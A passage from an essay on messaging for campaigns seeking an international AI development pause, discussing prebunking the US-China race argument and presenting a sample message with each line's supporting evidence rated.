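Campaigners can also answer a claim before people hear it, which psychologists call prebunking. They warn people that someone will try to persuade them, then explain what is wrong with a weakened version of the argument. Most research on prebunking concerns false or misleading claims. The race narrative is harder to prebunk because it may be partly true, since a country that slows AI development alone may fall behind its rivals.

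An honest warning might read: "You will hear that China would overtake us if we stopped. That is a good reason not to stop alone, and this proposal only takes effect if China stops too." This acknowledges the valid part of the objection and prepares listeners for the confusion that Scott Alexander mocked in his dialogue about pausing AI. It works only if the campaign's proposal includes China.

A weaker reply may be enough to answer the inevitability narrative. In Laurin's experiments, people resisted a restriction when they thought it had even a small chance of failing. Campaigners may therefore need to show only that nobody knows a treaty is impossible, not that one is likely. Promising more would be false reassurance, and supporters who expect an easy victory may give up when the first negotiations fail.

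### A sample message, line by line

The message below is for Americans who already worry about AI. It leaves out attacks on the companies' motives, because these don't give people a reason to think limits would work. It admits that AI will be harder to limit than ozone-depleting chemicals, since an opponent would otherwise point this out. No experiment has tested the message as a whole, so the last column rates the evidence for each line separately.

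| Line | Belief it targets | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 1,200 people who work at AI companies have warned that AI could advance beyond our ability to control it." | The danger is real | Weak. In Engagious' focus groups, warnings from industry leaders convinced liberals more than conservatives. |
| "But nobody has to train the next, more powerful system. People decide whether to do it." | Limits are possible | Weak. Similar explanations slightly reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, but FrameWorks Institute reports no gain in collective efficacy. |
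| "Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast." | Other people would join in | Moderate on climate, where correcting mistaken beliefs about others raised support for action. Untested on AI. The claim itself is well supported. |
| "We don't have to stop alone. America can offer China a deal in which both countries stop." | Rivals would hold back | Moderate on climate, where people wanted to do more when other countries did. Untested on AI, and most Americans distrust Beijing. |
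| "Training these systems takes thousands of scarce chips, so inspectors would know what to look for." | Rivals couldn't easily cheat | No test of its effect on opinion. Experts also disagree about how well inspections would work. |
| "Governments agreed to cut the chemicals destroying the ozone layer within two years of learning about the hole. AI will be harder, but they can act quickly." | Governments can adopt limits | Weak. The history is accurate but the analogy is loose, and success stories about climate are only a distant test. |
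| "A pause would give researchers time to learn how to control these systems before anyone builds them." | A pause would reduce the danger | Very weak. One man's account of changing his mind supports it, and nobody knows how much time researchers need. |
| "Ask your senators to support talks on a deal that both countries can check." | My own action counts | Weak. Most people are able to do this, but in the experiment on AI and jobs, readers who wanted more government action were no more willing to sign a petition. |
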